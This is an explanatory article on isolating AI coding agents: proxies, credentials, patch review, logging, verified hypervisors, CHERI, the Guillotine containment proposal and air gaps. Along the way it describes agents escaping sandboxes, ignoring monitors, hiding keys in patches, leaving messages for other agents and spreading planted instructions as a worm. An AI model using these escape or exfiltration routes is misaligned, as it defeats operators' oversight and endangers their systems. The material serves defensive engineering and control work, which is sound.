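Installing packages is the only part of the job that needs a network. The NCSC describes four levels of network access, ranging from unrestricted access to no external connection with a locally hosted model. For particularly risky work, the NCSC prefers a disconnected environment, with tools and information downloaded beforehand. Otherwise, it recommends denying connections by default and allowing only those the task requires.

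In the virtual-machine design that Anthropic describes, the guest has no external network interface, only a direct channel to a proxy on the host that checks each request against a list of permitted destinations. Some software ignores proxy settings, including the standard "fetch" function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript. Such software fails to connect instead of bypassing the filter, although someone may have to reconfigure it before the tests will run. The guest also cannot make its own DNS queries, which removes the kind of gap that an OpenAI agent found in September.

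NVIDIA's red team, which tests systems by attacking them, considers such filtering mandatory for agents. An open connection can let data out and can also let an outside attacker control the sandbox remotely and explore further from there.

Some filters protect only the company's internal network. *GitOps-Secured AI Workspaces*, a post on Google's developer forum, configures a sandbox that cannot reach private networks or the cloud's metadata server, from which machines can obtain credentials. The sandbox can still reach the public internet. This may be acceptable for testing public code, but code in the sandbox could send a private repository to an outside server.

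For the repair job, the list needs only one entry, the package registry. The agent could still send data out through the registry, so the proxy should permit downloads and refuse uploads. A download request also contains text that the agent chose, such as a package's name, and an internal server that looks up unknown names in the public registry would pass that text on. A server that holds a fixed set of packages and forwards nothing would close this route, but the agent then couldn't try an unapproved library, which the repair sometimes needs.

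The company can also disconnect the sandbox after the installation and run the tests offline. Tests that call an outside service will then fail, and an agent that discovers a missing package has to ask for the connection again. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that applies the same idea to permissions in general, withdrawing each one when the subtask that needed it ends.

### The proxy is a target too

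A proxy processes requests that the agent wrote, so an agent can use a flaw in the proxy to escape the sandbox, as happened with OpenAI's package server. A proxy or package server for sandboxes should also prevent agents from leaving messages for one another.

Simple proxies check the host name that the client supplies and pass the encrypted traffic on unread. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach other hosts despite this check. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can examine the whole request, but the sandbox must then trust the proxy's certificate, which takes work to set up. The proxy also needs more code to interpret what the agent sends, which enlarges the attack surface. Decryption is probably worthwhile for a proxy that allows large public sites with many users, where the host name alone is a poor guide to where data will end up. It adds less if the only destination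 is an internal server the company controls.

The proxy also needs its own isolation. If it runs on a separate machine with no access to internal systems, an agent that takes it over gains an internet connection and any credentials the proxy holds, but not access to the company's network. METR follows a similar principle in Hawk, its system for running evaluations. METR's *Hardening high risk evals* explains that permission to use the internet does not give a task access to anything inside the cluster of machines that runs the tests. If a task requests internet access when the operator's settings allow none, Hawk refuses it at the start.

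Such guarantees may not hold with a different provider. METR's *Sandbox network isolation* tells users who run tests on another provider's sandboxes to verify the isolation there before relying on it. The misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular shows the risk of assuming that a sandbox is isolated.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

If the package server requires a password or token, the proxy can add it to each permitted request, so the agent never sees it. The agent needs no repository credential because the harness copies the code in and takes the patch out.

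The agent can still misuse the access, so the token should only allow it to read this project's packages. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity and making credentials as short-lived as possible. With separate identities, the company can cut off one agent without stopping the others and see in its records which agent made a request. But it has to issue and withdraw credentials for every task, possibly thousands a day.

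Collecting credentials in a proxy makes it a more attractive target. Using a proxy that serves only repair jobs and holds only their tokens limits what an attacker could gain by compromising it.

### Checked, then changed

If the harness scans the finished patch inside the sandbox and then copies it out, a background process started during the tests could change the file between the two steps. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Even if the scan was correct, the harness may copy out a version it never scanned.

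The remedy is to copy the patch out first, check the copy, and apply that same copy. QEMU needs the same precaution when it reads a queue that the guest can change. For packages, the company should approve a hash of the file, not just a name and version number, because the file published under that name and version may change after approval.

Rashidi finds the same pattern in several places where agents act on stale information. A web page can change between an agent's reading it and clicking, and one study found this weakness across ten open-source browser agents. Another study used 66 tasks to test a defence that rewrote prompts, monitored for changes and merged the check and the action into one tool. The share of runs with such an error fell from 12 to 8 per cent. This usefully reduces accidents, but an attacker could still look for the remaining cases. Checking a fixed copy is better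 wherever the harness can make one.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had two flaws that could take effect before the user agreed to trust a project. CVE-2025-59536 allowed the project's code to run, and CVE-2026-21852 allowed a malicious repository to obtain data, including the user's Anthropic keys. Anthropic fixed them in versions 1.0.111 and 2.0.65, respectively. Rashidi compares the first flaw to a time-of-check error, in which something changes after a check, but in both cases the program acted before the check was complete. Keeping the keys in a proxy would have prevented their theft in the second case.

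### The patch comes back

The agent's patch has to leave the sandbox, and no isolation technology can make it safe. Once someone applies the patch, running the tests is enough to execute the agent's code, which may happen on a developer's laptop or on a build server that holds the company's credentials.

The harness should therefore treat the patch as untrusted input. It can limit the patch's size, reject changes outside the project's folder, and flag any change to build scripts, package lists or the tests themselves. It should then apply the patch to a clean copy of the project in a new sandbox and run the original tests there, because the agent controlled the first sandbox and could have altered the results. A legitimate repair may have to change a test or add a package, and a person then has to decide whether to accept the change.

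The people and programs that review the patch are also at risk. Red Hat (2026) cites Microsoft research, published in June, showing that instructions hidden in proposed changes on GitHub could make automated agents leak secrets. An AI reviewer therefore needs its own sandbox and should have no credentials worth stealing. It can also be wrong without being attacked. Docker describes a code-review agent that invented a security flaw, including a CVE number, and recommended dangerous fixes.

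Human review is slower and has its own limits. In Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), a developer describes using an agent to move a blog of 146 posts to new software. The result worked well, but he no longer fully understood his own code. A reviewer in that position may approve a harmful change because it looks like the rest. Small patches are easier to check, which is a good reason to give the agent one failing test at a time.

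A patch can be dangerous even if the agent is honest. Rashidi cites a benchmark of 105 programming tasks based on real flaws, on which the best combination of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure only 23.8 per cent of the time.

### After each task

When the repair is finished, the company destroys the virtual machine, along with any background processes, altered tools or notes left for later agents. Docker says a user can delete one of its sandboxes and start another in seconds. The next task needs its packages installed again unless the company starts it from a saved image that contains them. Rashidi mentions a system that records only what has changed and returns to an earlier state within a few milliseconds.

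A shared cache of packages or build results would also save time, but anything an agent writes there remains after its sandbox is deleted. Sandboxes should only read from the cache, and a separate process that runs no agent's code should fill it.

Disposal makes patching easier, because the company can stop sending new tasks to a host, wait for the current ones to finish and restart it with a new kernel. This requires spare hosts, and an update will occasionally break something. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) warns that attackers may use AI to develop exploits within hours and to combine several less severe flaws. That makes it hard to justify waiting for a monthly maintenance window or ignoring every flaw with a moderate score. The proxy, the harness and the guest's image need updates too. Patching quickly doesn't protect against unknown flaws, or against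 flaws for which the company's Linux distribution has not yet released a fix.

The company should also keep its logs outside the guest, where an agent with root cannot edit them. The harness can record each command and its result, the proxy can record each request, and the host can record how much processor time and disk the guest uses. The NCSC advises collecting such records in near real time and, where possible, storing them so that nobody can alter them. The logs may contain private code or secrets from a command's output, so they need protection too. Logging lets staff find and stop a problem, though it cannot prevent one by itself. AISI's staff stopped one within an hour of noticing unexpected Tor traffic.

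Stopping an agent may take more than ending its process. The NCSC recommends being able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model quickly. In the repair job, the harness, the proxy and the host can each do part of this. *Securing AI testing environments*, which ASD's ACSC published in November 2026 for organisations that test models' hacking skills, advises testing emergency shutdown procedures. OpenAI's automatic shutdown had failed in an incident two months earlier. The NCSC also suggests that organisations new to running agents start in office hours, when more people are watching, before letting them run overnight.

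### What products and laboratories use

Current products differ mostly in the outer boundary. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which is for use without containers, relies on Bubblewrap on Linux, Seatbelt on macOS, and a filtering proxy on both. For isolation from the host's kernel, Anthropic recommends gVisor or a virtual machine, and rates both excellent if the operator sets them up correctly. It says gVisor can slow programs that constantly open and close files by 10 to 200 times. Installing packages often means writing thousands of small files, so a virtual machine is probably the better choice for the repair job. In every setup that Anthropic's guide describes, the harness runs inside the sandbox, unlike in Anthropic's own hosted service.

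Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* can run agents under gVisor, which operators select with one line in a configuration file. Docker's sandboxes use microVMs. Docker wrote its own monitor because Firecracker does not run natively on macOS or Windows, where many developers work. Docker overstates its design's security when it claims that the design leaves "no path back to the host" and involves no trade-off. The agent can still reach the files and connections that the user chooses, and on Linux the product depends on KVM and inherits its flaws. Outsiders have also had less time to find mistakes in the new monitor than in Firecracker or QEMU.

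AISI released its sandboxing tools for Inspect in August 2025. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes them as a set of open-source plugins, with guidance on matching the sandbox to the risk of the test. Inspect can now run tests in virtual machines on Amazon's cloud or on an organisation's own servers, and AISI also lists third-party plugins, such as one for Modal's containers. An evaluator can move a test to a stronger sandbox without rewriting the harness. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. AISI quotes it as saying that features such as secure sandboxes would have taken months to build. Other governments' institutions have also adopted the toolkit.

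### When two layers fail together

Two layers that each fail once in 100 times fail together once in 10,000 times, but only if their failures are independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a flaw in a kernel that both layers use. This flaw defeats both layers once in 1,000 times. Each layer also fails for reasons of its own about nine times in 1,000, so the chance that both fail is about

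0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.00108

That is about once in 925 times, almost 11 times as often as with independent failures. Adding a third layer that uses the same kernel could not bring the rate below once in 1,000. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for real sandboxes. Rashidi found no study that compared isolation systems with access controls on the same benchmark, and none that measured how often they fail together.

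Red Hat combined OpenShell, NVIDIA's tool for restricting an agent's file access and network traffic, with Red Hat's own version of Kata Containers and tested the two layers against two attacks. The first attack sent secrets to an outside server. The second used CVE-2026-31431, a Linux kernel flaw that let an unprivileged process corrupt the kernel's in-memory copies of files, which containers on the same machine can share.

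| Attack | Kata alone | OpenShell alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending secrets out | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Kernel flaw | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

The results show that the layers cover different threats, but not that they fail independently. OpenShell's proxy shares a kernel with the agent, and Red Hat acknowledges that a kernel attack could corrupt the proxy. An agent that took control of the guest's kernel might therefore be able to disable the proxy's filter. The virtual machine would still protect the host, but it would not stop the agent from sending out the secrets.

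Isolation layers can share dependencies other than a kernel. According to Australian advice on isolating industrial control systems, described in iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, shared virtualisation and storage platforms, login services, DNS and even clocks can undermine a separation that looks complete. A company building an agent sandbox should look for these too. In the repair job, the proxy and the log store should run on machines other than the agent's host. If they ran on that host, a single flaw in KVM could let an agent escape its virtual machine, remove its network restrictions and erase the record of both.

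## Can a stronger boundary be built?

The repair job's sandbox still depends on KVM and the Linux kernel around it. In 2026, researchers disclosed six flaws in this code that let guests attack their hosts. Patches remove such flaws one at a time. Developers have also tried to rule out whole kinds of flaw in advance, using mathematical proof, safer or smaller programs, special hardware or physical separation.

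### A kernel with a proof

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that manages memory, processor time and messages between programs and leaves drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary processes. In 2009 its developers finished a proof that its C code does what its specification describes and nothing else. The specification is a mathematical account of how each system call changes the kernel's state. The proof shows that every step the C code can take matches a step the specification allows, and a program called a proof assistant checks the reasoning. The work took roughly 20 person-years, including the tools the team had to create.

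Later proofs cover the machine code that the processor runs, so users of some configurations no longer have to trust the compiler. Other proofs show that the specification enforces isolation, meaning that a program without authorisation cannot change another's data, interfere with its resources or learn its secrets.

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a functional defect in its verified code, which is about 10,000 lines long. Over the same period, people found defects in unverified parts, including the multicore support, the code that uses Intel's VT-x and the boot code. The proof probably explains much of the difference, although some of the unverified parts are also harder to get right.

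These exceptions matter for containing an agent because nearly all servers have several cores, and on an Intel machine seL4 would run its guests through the unverified VT-x code. A 2024 presentation from seL4 counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified, and seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists the security proofs for 64-bit Arm as in progress.

Even a verified configuration depends on assumptions. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs take for granted that about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the hardware all work correctly. They also assume that any device able to access memory directly is absent or behaves properly, and no verified configuration covers the IOMMU, which would restrict such a device. An ordinary network card accesses memory directly, so its driver must also be proved correct for the guarantee to hold.

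The confidentiality proof covers information stored inside the kernel but not timing, so it does not rule out most leaks through shared hardware. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes mechanisms to prevent timing channels, but the proofs for them are unfinished.

The operator can also undo the isolation by granting too many permissions. If one component has permission to write to another's memory, the kernel will correctly allow it. In some configurations, a verified start-up program reads a list of permissions and provably sets up the system to match it. This prevents setup errors, but the list itself can still grant too much access.

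A verified kernel also limits the harm that unverified code running on it can do. Trustworthy Systems, a research group that works on seL4, explains that each guest has its own virtual machine monitor, and that an attacker who takes over a monitor still cannot break the isolation between guests. A guest that exploited a flaw like VENOM would gain control of its own monitor but not of other guests.

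### Verified hypervisors

An operator who replaces Linux with seL4 loses much of the software that Linux hosts run. SeKVM, from researchers at Columbia University, instead keeps KVM and divides it in two. A small trusted core controls the nested page tables and the guests' saved state, while the rest of KVM and the host's Linux kernel run with fewer privileges. Its proof covers the core on Arm servers with several processors, including their shared page tables and cached translations. A guest that exploits a flaw in the less privileged part could still take over the host's Linux, but it should not be able to read other guests' memory.

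Amazon has put a similar division into commercial service. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, describes a component written in Rust that the rest of Amazon's hypervisor must go through to reach a guest's memory, registers or devices. It became generally available on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processors in June 2026. Some 330,000 lines of machine-checked models and proofs establish that the component behaves as specified, avoids memory errors and keeps each guest's private data secret and intact. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, credits decades of progress in theorem proving and programming languages for making such proofs possible.

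At launch the proofs covered only the calls that start, run and remove a virtual machine, and they assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs. Until that happens, customers have to rely on Amazon's account of what the specification contains.

Android's protected KVM also separates a small hypervisor from the main kernel, so that a guest's secrets can survive an attack on Android itself. Its developers use a method that takes less work than a proof, and which Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod's *Escaping the Quicksand* recommends for existing systems. They write the specification as a program that can check whether any observed behaviour is allowed, then run it alongside the hypervisor and look for disagreements. Tests can be generated automatically because nobody has to work out each expected answer by hand. This method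 finds mistakes but doesn't prove that none remain. Developers can attempt a proof later from the same specification.

These proofs address flaws in which a hypervisor's records of memory stop matching, as happened in Januscape, Zapscape and the DigitalOcean demonstration. A proof must show that the records match after every sequence of operations, including the rare reset path that testers overlook. It helps only with the code it covers, so support for nested virtualisation, where most of the 2026 flaws lay, would need its own specification and proof.

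### Safer languages and fewer devices

Rewriting a monitor in a memory-safe language such as Rust takes much less work than proving it correct. Safe Rust code would have stopped an overflow like VENOM's, but monitors also need sections marked "unsafe" to share memory with guests, and the compiler cannot check every access in those sections.

Firecracker had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-5747, which Anthropic reported to AWS in April 2026. According to Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough*, a guest with root could change a virtual device's settings after the device was active, causing Firecracker to write outside the intended memory. The guest could crash Firecracker or possibly run code on the host, though the jailer should have confined that code. AWS fixed the flaw and said its own services were unaffected. The faulty code supported the PCI bus, which the 2020 version of Firecracker lacked.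 Customers keep asking for features, and adding them weakens the protection that comes from keeping the monitor small.

Edera sells a sandbox that goes further by omitting device emulation. Its guests run on Xen and have no virtual disk controller or network card. A guest makes a request by writing a structured message into memory it shares with domain 0, Xen's managing guest, where a Rust program reads the message and carries out the request. The design has no emulated registers, so it cannot have flaws in them.

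Edera's broader claim, that its design lacks the attack surface where AI is finding flaws, is a sales argument, and Edera gave its own product the only A in its comparison. The program in domain 0 still interprets data from hostile guests, and Edera says the flaws to expect are errors in handling the shared memory. A single program serves every guest on the machine, whereas each Firecracker process serves one, so a successful attack could expose more customers. Flaws like PwnEscape also remain possible if the guest's network packets reach Linux's networking code.

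Edera is more candid that Xen is written in C and has had serious flaws of its own, that Xen's support for confidential computing is less advanced than KVM's, and that its own product has been used less than its competitors' products. A 2025 audit by Trail of Bits found no high- or medium-severity flaws at the boundary, which is encouraging, but it covered only one version.

### CHERI

CHERI changes the processor instead of the programming language. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is an address, and a program can turn any number into one. A CHERI pointer also records the range of memory it covers and what the program may do there. The processor keeps a hidden tag for each valid pointer and clears it if the program tampers with the pointer's bits. A write past the end of a buffer causes a fault. This works even for old C code, once developers recompile it and adapt the parts that treat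 pointers as plain numbers. Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers at Cambridge, describes machine-checked proofs of CHERI's protections, including proofs for Arm's prototype, Morello.

Pointers double in size, from 64 bits to 128. In a list where each entry holds an 8-byte number and a pointer to the next entry, an entry grows from 16 bytes to 32, because the larger pointer must start at an address that is a multiple of 16 bytes. Tags add one bit for every 128 bits of memory, or less than 1 per cent. A program that mostly processes large blocks of numbers has few pointers, so it uses little extra memory.

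CHERI could have turned VENOM from an escape into a crash. It would have helped less with the flaw at DigitalOcean, where the processor itself followed a stale page table. Page tables contain physical addresses, not CHERI pointers, so CHERI does not check them. A hypervisor written in Rust can likewise put the wrong page number in a table. Under CHERI, a stale pointer can also stay valid until software finds and cancels it, so use-after-free errors need further measures.

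Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod welcome both Rust and CHERI but consider replacing all existing software infeasible. They expect that even if everyone adopted both, flaws at higher and lower levels would become more prominent. PwnEscape supports this, since the immediate mistake was trusting a position in a packet that the guest had supplied.

### Guillotine

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a computer designed to contain a hostile AI. The attacker is the trained model itself as it processes requests. Ordinary agent sandboxes confine the code a model writes and leave its weights on another server, but Guillotine would confine the weights and the computation that uses them. It aims to prevent the model from studying its sandbox to find a way out and from improving itself without limit.

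The design runs the model's software and the hypervisor on separate, dedicated sets of processor cores. Each set has its own caches and main memory, and no wires connect the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. The design doesn't need nested page tables, because the model has no physical path to the memory they would protect. It doesn't need trap-and-emulate either, because none of the model cores' instructions can affect the hypervisor.

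The hypervisor cores can pause a model core, read and change its memory, clear its caches or cut its power. They can also prevent the model from creating new executable code, which is meant to stop it from rewriting itself.

To use a device, including a graphics processor, the model writes a request to shared memory and signals a hypervisor core. The hypervisor examines the request, operates the device and writes the result back to the shared memory. The hypervisor can therefore record everything the model sends and receives. A limit on the rate of signals keeps the model from overloading the hypervisor.

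Six isolation levels determine what happens if a detector or the administrators suspect misbehaviour:

| Level | Effect |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its permitted connections |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts or records more of them |
| Severed | The model has no connections but stays on for study |
| Offline | All cores lose power and switches disconnect the cables |
| Decapitation | The system damages the cables, so that people must replace them |
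| Immolation | Fire, flooding or other means destroy the equipment |

Seven administrators share control of the isolation. Five must agree to relax it, but three can tighten it. If the model persuaded four of them to help it, the other three could still block any relaxation and shut the model down. The hypervisor cores and the administrators' console also exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if these stop. In the remaining layer, which is legal, regulators would require dangerous models to run on such machines, inspect the machines in person and reduce the liability of companies that comply.

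Guillotine would eliminate the leaks that depend on sharing a core or a cache with the hypervisor. The model could still time its requests, and Lampson pointed out that such timing can carry information. The hypervisor could also mishandle requests, so Mickens and colleagues want a formal proof that it is correct.

Nobody has built Guillotine or measured its speed. Passing every graphics processor request through a checking program could be slow, and the proposal doesn't estimate the delay. The ban on new executable code would stop a model from injecting machine code, but not from writing a program for an interpreter that is already present, because the interpreter treats the program as data. Guillotine also depends heavily on a misbehaviour detector, which the proposal treats as a black box and includes in the trusted computing base. When OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in June 2026,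 staff let the evaluation continue, and a kill switch would not have changed that decision.

### Separate machines and one-way links

Customers can already buy some physical separation. AWS assigns processor cores to one customer's virtual machine at a time and does not share their first- and second-level caches with other virtual machines. This blocks many of the leaks that depend on sharing a core, but it offers less protection against leaks through the larger caches and memory chips that several cores may share.

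If code escapes from a virtual machine on a dedicated computer without a network, it reaches a computer that holds nothing else. An air gap, the absence of any network link to other computers, would have blocked nearly every route that agents used in the incidents of 2026. It also removes much of what makes agents useful, because in the repair job, for example, the agent would have only the packages and documentation that someone had copied in beforehand.

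The model is a bigger obstacle to an air gap. A harness on another machine needs a two-way connection to send each command and get the result back. To disconnect the agent fully, the operator must put both the harness and the model behind the air gap, which requires having the weights and enough hardware to run them. The operator then has to protect the weights as well as the repository.

A one-way link, or data diode, is a compromise that lets data travel in only one direction. It typically has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, with nothing that could send a signal back. An inward link can deliver packages and security updates without giving the agent a way to send anything out. The receiver cannot report a damaged file, so the sender has to transmit extra data for error correction or send everything more than once. An outward link can carry logs to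 another machine without letting the agent receive a reply if it attacks that machine, but the logging software must still treat the logs' contents as hostile.

The patch eventually has to cross the gap too. A 4-kilobyte patch can hold 128 encryption keys of 32 bytes each, and a reviewer may not recognise them if the agent disguises them as test data.

### A verified agent framework

If an agent must have connections, another approach is to prove what it can do with them. Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, in *Containment Verification* (May 2026). Much like a harness, a framework turns the model's output into actions.

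They describe the framework as a machine that moves from state to state. In state s, the model chooses an action a. The framework produces an event e, such as reading a file, and moves to a new state s′. A safety policy is a condition on all four, written

Π(s, a, e, s′)

The verification tool, Dafny, treats the model as a procedure that might return any action in the permitted format, so the condition has to hold for every possible choice. The proof first shows that a simplified machine obeys the policy whatever actions it receives. It then shows that the detailed machine starts in a matching state, and that each of its steps matches a step of the simplified one and preserves the policy. By induction, no sequence of actions can break the policy, however capable the model is.

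The policy for PocketFlow lets the agent read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools and take a limited number of steps. Language models wrote the specification and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run, and Dafny checked each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Dafny then translated the verified code into Python.

The guarantee covers only actions that pass through the framework in one of the four formats the proof models. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that it breaks down if an approved tool is a general shell, because the proof then shows only that the agent used the shell. The repair job has this problem because it needs to run arbitrary tests. The proof also doesn't cover flaws in Python, the kernel or the hardware, and Moon and Varshney recommend using a sandbox as well.

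The specification can fail too. In one test, the language model writing it found no suitable place for an important action and left the corresponding field empty. The safety condition was then true because it applied to nothing, yet the specification passed all three of the pipeline's quality checks.

A narrow interface could still have helped at OpenAI. If the agents' only network action had been to request a named package and version from a fixed list, they could not have used that action to post messages or send requests to other sites. But their containers could also contact the package server directly, and the proof applies only if no such second path exists.

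The routes remove different escapes, and some are much closer to everyday use than others:

| Route | Escapes it removes | Escapes it leaves | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified kernel or hypervisor | Memory-management flaws in the verified code | Timing leaks, unverified drivers, excessive permissions | In use, including at Amazon |
| Rust monitors | Most memory errors in devices | Logic errors, unsafe sections, KVM | In wide use |
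| No device emulation | Flaws in emulated devices | Flaws in message handling and the hypervisor | On sale |
| CHERI | Most out-of-bounds accesses | Page-table errors, logic errors, timing leaks | Arm's Morello is a prototype |
| Guillotine | Nested-page-table flaws and leaks through shared cores | Flaws in request handling, misuse of permitted connections | Proposal only |
| Air gap | Network escapes and leaks to neighbours | Harmful results that people carry out | In use for sensitive systems |
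| Verified agent framework | Forbidden actions through the modelled interface | Anything done through a shell or below the framework | Research demonstration |

### Will the flaws run out?

The case for these routes is weaker if AI can find and fix nearly all the flaws in existing software. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, points to the 271 Firefox flaws that Mozilla found with Anthropic's model and fixed, which "will never again be available to attackers". But by September Schneier had endorsed the conclusion that ordinary virtual machines have too much attack surface to hold a capable agent. The two views are compatible because an attacker may need only one flaw, and a program can still have one after hundreds are fixed.

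Whether the supply of flaws runs out depends on how fast developers add new ones. Suppose, for illustration, that they add 20 a year and searches remove half of those present each year. The number of flaws settles at 20 ÷ 0.5 = 40. If AI tools raise the share removed to 80 per cent but also double the number added, it settles at 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, so the software ends up slightly worse despite much better searching. Code that nobody changes gains no new flaws, so its stock of flaws shrinks every year. A small, stable monitor therefore benefits more from AI searches than a kernel that takes in new features every few months.

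Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod expect an unfavourable outcome. They argue that cheaper programming will lead to ever larger programs, that AI searches will catch some of the errors but probably not all, and that the same searches help attackers at least as much as defenders.

An operator also cannot easily tell when all the flaws have been found. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, borrows a comparison with fishing in a murky lake, where an empty net may mean only that the fisherman needs different equipment. The overlap between two independent searches can be used to estimate the total number of flaws. If each search finds 100 flaws and 80 are the same, the usual estimate is 100 × 100 ÷ 80 = 125, of which the searches have found 120. But this estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. Two searches by similar models may agree closely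 and both miss a kind of flaw that neither model can recognise.

Saxe distinguishes flaws visible in the code alone, such as buffer overflows, from flaws that depend on what people intended. Searching the code cannot reveal that a nurse should not see a particular record if nobody has written down that rule. Defenders of hypervisors have an advantage here because their main rule, that a guest must not touch memory outside its own, is unusually clear. They have less of an advantage at the proxy, where someone has to decide which requests are legitimate.

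Edera takes the most pessimistic view, arguing that AI can fully explore a 50,000-line monitor in hours and will find flaws faster than developers can fix them. But if a model can explore all of the code, the program's developers can run the same search before each release, and they should run out of flaws to fix sooner in a short program than in a long one. The argument is stronger for the Linux kernel, which is far larger and whose fixes can take weeks to reach operators.

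Proving that a boundary is secure could replace the search for flaws in it, and AI may make such proofs easier to produce. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod note that a small conventional program can check a proof, so it doesn't matter whether an unreliable model wrote it. People still have to agree on the specifications of processors, programming languages and operating systems that such proofs rely on. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod estimate that a big step forward would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, more than a typical research programme but a tiny fraction of current spending on AI. No single company has much reason to pay, because its competitors would benefit too. Saxe adds that a proof holds only if its assumptions do. For example, a program may be provably safe when given safe data, but download its data from a trusted website that an attacker has taken over.

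In a third position, the number of flaws matters less. APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026) suggests asking what an attacker can do after finding any flaw, instead of trying to predict which flaws an attacker will find. It estimates that three automatically enforced rules, applied consistently, would have impeded about 65 per cent of the incidents in a collection of public breach reports. One rule requires a physical security key at login, so that a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. The same reasoning supports moving credentials out of an agent sandbox to a proxy and keeping nothing else of value on the host.

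Green warns of a danger that would remain even if every sandboxing flaw were fixed. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he uses the agents' message board at OpenAI to argue that personal agents connected by email, Slack or shared documents provide the conditions for a worm, a program that spreads by itself. A planted message would take over one agent, which would then pass the message to the next.

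OpenAI's researchers have found that models will pass on instructions of this kind, though Green knew of no case outside tests. Such a worm would not need to escape from a sandbox, because the agents it infects are meant to read and send messages. Even a verified hypervisor would deliver those messages. An operator could slow the worm by limiting which agents may write where others read, but this would also limit the cooperation that makes groups of agents useful.
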